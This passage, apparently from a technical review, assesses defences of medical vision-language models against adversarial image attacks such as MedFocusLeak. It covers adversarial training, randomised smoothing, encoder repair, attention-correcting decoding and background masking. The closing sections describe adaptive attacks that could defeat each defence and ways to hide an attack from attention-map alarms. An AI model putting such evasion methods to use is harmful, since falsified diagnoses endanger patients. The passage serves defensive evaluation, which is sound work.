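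Pramana and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning makes the model more robust, because adversarially trained Think scored 2.18 points higher under attack than adversarially trained Instruct. But Think had an extra stage of adversarial training. With ordinary fine-tuning, Think scored slightly lower than Instruct under attack, so the chain of thought alone gave no protection.

Two further tests could separate the explanations. One would give Instruct a comparable second stage of adversarial training that rewards correct answers instead of reasoning. The other would attack the trained Think model with its reasoning turned off. Until these tests are run, the extra training explains the difference at least as well as the reasoning does.

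### What adversarial training may leave open

Pramana and colleagues tested their model only with projected gradient descent on the image, the same type of attack they used in training. They did not test an attention-shift attack, a transfer attack or an attack on the reasoning process. Such attacks could do more damage within the same perturbation limit, because the five gradient steps used in training are not guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation.

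Attacks that shift attention may be especially easy to miss. Lovisotto and colleagues found that an attacker's gradient was typically much weaker through the attention weights than through the value vectors. Training a model against attacks on its final answer might therefore make it robust to changed values but expose it to few large shifts in attention. MedFocusLeak and a white-box attack with an attention-shift term in its loss would both be useful tests of this.

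### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a new attack will fail, but randomised smoothing can, though only for small perturbations. The defender adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of the scan, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is far more common than any other, a small change to the original scan can't alter the counts enough to replace it.

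Pramana and colleagues describe how to calculate the certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can change the winning answer:

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_L).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_L$ is a cautious estimate of how often the model gives the winning answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for 99%. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 and a $p_L$ of 99% give a radius of 0.58.

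This radius is an L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. MedFocusLeak's budget limits each value separately, so the total distance can be much larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each one by 16/255 gives a distance of

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 24.3.$$

If the background squares covered a quarter of the image, the largest possible distance would be halved to about 12.2, still 21 times the radius in the example. A radius of 0.58 would cover a change of less than half a brightness step to every pixel, or a change of 16 steps to about 29 pixels.

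More noise increases the radius, but not by enough. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, $p_L$ is about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is only 3.2 times $\sigma$. Certifying a distance of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.8, almost four times the full range from black to white, which would hide any lesion.

At MedGemma's input size of 896 by 896 pixels, the attack's distance would be four times as large, although a model can also average out more noise when it has more pixels. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, because smoothing can weaken attacks that it isn't guaranteed to stop.

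Within its radius, the guarantee applies to every perturbation, including one that shifts attention. However, Pramana and colleagues report no certified radii for their model. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation for large VLMs, since 10,000 noisy copies would require 10,000 model runs for one answer. Voting also works best when there are few possible answers. Two correct reports on the same X-ray may use different words, so the defender would first have to reduce each report to a diagnosis.

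### Repairing the image encoder

Some defences modify a finished model instead of training it again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, tested a repair for CLIP-style models on images from their own attack, which imitates changes in an imaging pipeline. The repair adds one trainable matrix $W$ to the output of the image encoder:

$$\tilde{T} = T + T W^\top,$$

where $T$ contains the encoder's tokens and $\tilde{T}$ contains the repaired ones. The rest of the encoder stays fixed, so the repair is cheap to train.

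The training uses only unaltered images. Its loss rewards correct classification and penalises changes in the model's preference for one class when an image is mildly processed. A second version uses another encoder as a teacher. The training compares every pair of patch tokens within each encoder and trains the repaired model to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities.

Chen and colleagues report that the repair improved accuracy on attacked MRI, X-ray and CT images, and that the teacher increased the gain. Accuracy was still clearly lower than on unaltered images, especially for X-ray and CT. But they tested the repaired encoders on stored images that the attack had optimised for the original encoders. Any change to an encoder might disrupt an attack fitted closely to it, even if an attacker could quickly find a new attack.

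The choice of models also makes the gains harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose the teachers partly for their accuracy under attack. UniMed-CLIP, the X-ray teacher, was only 58.5% accurate on unaltered X-rays, compared with 85.5% for the model it taught, Rad-CLIP. Each test set had equal numbers of positive and negative images, so guessing would score 50%.

For CT, the model under repair was UniMed-CLIP, whose accuracy the attack had reduced from 54.0% to 8.5%. A repaired model could reach 50% by giving the same answer for every scan. Chen and colleagues found that the repaired CT model sometimes did slightly better than the original on unaltered scans, but note that the original was weak.

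Chen and colleagues tested the repair only on CLIP-style classifiers and did not test it against an attention-shift attack. These classifiers have no cross-modal attention, so the repair has no direct effect on it. The repair might help a generative VLM that uses a similar encoder by making the patch tokens more stable.

### Correcting attention while the model answers

In *CMID*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use "attention shift" to mean that a model relies too much on the question and too little on the image, and "attention dispersion" to mean that its attention spreads over irrelevant parts of the image. Attention dispersion is closer to what MedFocusLeak is meant to cause, but their method, contrastive mutual information decoding, addresses errors on unaltered scans.

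CMID uses the model's own attention maps to find a focus area. It gives more weight to layers with concentrated attention, averages their maps and selects every patch with above-average attention. It then obtains the model's scores for possible next words, known as logits, from the full image, from the focus area alone and from the background alone. The corrected score is

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{full}} + R\left[\alpha(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{background}}) - \beta(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{focus}})\right].$$

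The difference multiplied by $\alpha$ estimates what the focus area adds to the answer, and CMID amplifies it. The difference multiplied by $\beta$ estimates what the background adds, and CMID subtracts it. The reliability score $R$, between 0 and 1, rises when removing the focus area changes the prediction more than removing the background does.

On yes-or-no questions, CMID raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 61.76% to 66.87% on VQA-RAD and from 54.09% to 58.01% on SLAKE. Beam search, a standard method that considers several possible answers at once, reached 65.07% and 56.49%. CMID took 12% longer per token than ordinary decoding and used 8% more memory.

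An attention-shift attack could make this correction select the wrong patches. In the 16-patch example, each of the four diagnostic patches had 18% of the attention before the attack, so CMID would correctly select them. After the attack, each had only 5%, less than the average of 6.25%, while the two altered patches had 37% each. CMID would then select only the altered patches and treat the lesion as background.

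Suppose the weighted sum in that example is the model's score for the disease, and hiding a patch removes its contribution without changing the other weights. With the false finding in place, the full image scores −0.54, the focus area −0.73 and the background 0.20. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the values in CMID, and $R$ at its maximum of 1, the corrected score would be −1.33, so the defence would make the model more confident in the false finding.

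The reliability score would not prevent this, because it measures how strongly an area affects the answer, not whether the area contains true evidence. The score would be more useful if the attack drew attention to neutral patches. Removing those patches would hardly affect the answer, so $R$ would be close to zero and CMID would make almost no correction, although the true evidence would stay diluted.

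Zhu and colleagues found that, on ambiguous scans, a poorly chosen focus area sometimes led CMID to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They did not test CMID on adversarial images. In general-purpose models, the attack by Wang and colleagues still increased false statements when the model used OPERA, which is a reason for caution about defences in medical models.

### Editing attention heads

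CRAFT, from a different team at Hunan University, suppresses a few attention heads that contribute to particular failures. It requires access to the model's internals and a search for the right heads in each model, but no retraining. Zhu and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. They caution that clinical use would require validating the threshold at which the model declines to answer.

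CRAFT's edits target false statements in the prompt and scans with hidden evidence, neither of which is an attention-shift attack. According to CRAFT, information from the image, the text and the model's learned knowledge follows competing paths to a decision. The edit against false statements weakens the text's influence and preserves the image's. This could be the wrong correction for MedFocusLeak, because that attack's false finding reaches the model through the image.

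The edit that encourages a model to answer "unknown" seems more promising against attacks that only dilute the evidence. If an attack also adds convincing false evidence, the edit may not stop the model from giving a wrong diagnosis. A test on attacked scans would need to count both the wrong diagnoses that the edit prevents and the correct diagnoses that it replaces with "unknown".

### Training attention to stay in place

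Developers could also train a model to keep its attention stable under attack. For each training scan $x$, they would compute an attacked version $x + \delta$ and penalise differences between the two attention maps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(x + \delta) + \lambda \|A(x + \delta) - A(x)\|^2.$$

Here $A$ is the attention map and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the shift in attention causes the wrong diagnosis, the penalty should help. In the 16-patch example, restoring the original attention changes the weighted sum from −0.54 to 0.66, even though the false finding is still in the background.

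Stable attention would not help if the attack changed the value vectors of the diagnostic patches. The penalty would also preserve any faults in the original attention map, and a model could keep the penalty low by producing nearly the same map for every scan.

Comparing this method with ordinary adversarial training would test the defence and help show whether moved attention causes the model's errors under attack. If the penalty kept attention in place but the model made just as many errors, moved attention would be unlikely to be their main cause.

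### Masking the background

MedFocusLeak changes only the background, which suggests a simple check. A hospital could have a segmentation model outline the diagnostic region, replace everything else with a neutral fill and ask the VLM the same question again. If the answer changed, a radiologist would review the scan. This check is inferred from how the attack works and is not an established defence.

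If the outline were correct, masking would remove every altered pixel and preserve the evidence, so it would work whether the attack moved the model's attention or added false content. But segmentation errors could defeat it. If the outline missed a small tumour, masking would remove it and might produce a false normal result. The segmentation model that draws the outline would also receive the altered scan, so an attacker might be able to mislead it too.

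Masking also removes context that doctors use. The size of the heart on an X-ray is meaningful only in relation to the chest, and a collapsed lung is easier to recognise next to a normal one. A larger outline would keep more context but also leave a larger area where pixels could be altered. If a condition affects most of the image, there may be almost no background to mask.

False alarms could make the check impractical. In the occlusion test by Sadanandan and Behzadan, most of the causal importance in MedGemma lay outside the radiologists' boxes, so masking everything outside the box could change many answers on unattacked scans. Suppose, hypothetically, that one scan in 10,000 is attacked and masking changes 10% of the answers for ordinary scans. Radiologists would have to review about 1,000 false alarms to find one attack.

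The reverse check has a similar problem. It hides the diagnostic region and keeps the background, and an unchanged answer might mean that the model was following planted content. But medical VLMs often give a diagnosis when the relevant region is missing, even without an attack, so the check would also flag many ordinary failures.

An attacker who knew about masking could alter the diagnostic region instead. GDA and SAGA already concentrate on parts of the image that matter to the model. Masking would leave the altered pixels in place, and both answers might be the same wrong diagnosis. The attacker would still have to change the lesion itself, where a radiologist might be more likely to notice.

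### Heatmaps and image checks as alarms

A hospital could also display an attention map beside each diagnosis and flag scans where the brightest area is in the background. This would be a weak warning sign, because attention sinks often make the background bright in unaltered images. Clinicians normally have no map from an unaltered copy of the scan to compare against, so they would struggle to tell an attack from the model's usual pattern.

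A normal attention map would not rule out an attack, because an attack can change the model's answer without visibly changing the average map. An attacker with access to a similar model could add a loss term that keeps the map close to the original. A hospital using a closed model would have no map to inspect.

Chen and colleagues tested a different way to detect attacks by asking general and medical VLMs whether an image was a plausible product of clinical imaging. The models had to give a judgement and a technical reason, then reconsider after a challenge. GPT and Gemini models were fairly reliable on unaltered images but much less so on attacked ones, and they made some errors with high confidence. The medical models, including MedGemma, scored 0% on all three types of attacked image.

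A score of zero probably means that these models called every attacked image plausible. A model could do that by answering "plausible" by default, without examining the image closely. CoDA is also designed to imitate normal processing, so these results do not show whether the same models would detect MedFocusLeak's altered squares, which the medical interns often rated as visible.

### Attackers who know the defence

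A defence may look effective because the attacker did not account for it. In security research, an adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns for a particular defence. The table compares the published tests with changes an informed attacker could make:

| Defence | Published test | Possible adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Altered scans with noise added | Optimise the average result over many noisy copies |
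| ComDefend | Altered scans after compression and rebuilding | Include both networks when computing the attack |
| SafeMed-R1 | Projected gradient descent on the image | Use a different loss or target the reasoning |
| CoDA's repair | Stored images from the original attack | Search again using the repaired encoder |
| CMID | Unaltered scans | Attack the corrected scores |

Some of these changes are small. MedFocusLeak already optimises its perturbation over random crops so that the perturbation does not depend on exact position, and the same optimisation could include random noise. CoDA's search needs only the model's scores, not gradients, so Chen and colleagues could have rerun it on the repaired encoders.

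Pramana and colleagues appear to have tested SafeMed-R1 with an attack computed on the trained model itself, which is a stronger test than reusing images from an attack on another model. But a gradient attack can fail on a model that isn't robust if its search is poor. They could check for this by using more steps and several random starting points, and by testing whether a much larger perturbation budget reduces accuracy to near zero. If accuracy stayed well above zero, the attack would probably be too weak to measure robustness.

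An outside attacker might not know which defence a hospital uses, which gives the hospital some protection. Relying on this would be risky, because vendors sell the same products to many hospitals and an attacker could test several common defences on surrogate models. A transfer attack that defeats all of them might also defeat the hospital's version.

An adaptive test of a defence against MedFocusLeak should start with scans that the defended model diagnoses correctly. Researchers would then recompute the attack with the defence included in the surrogate models and count how many of those diagnoses become wrong. Repeating the test without the attention-shift objective would show whether the defence stops attention-shift attacks in particular or only weakens perturbations in general.
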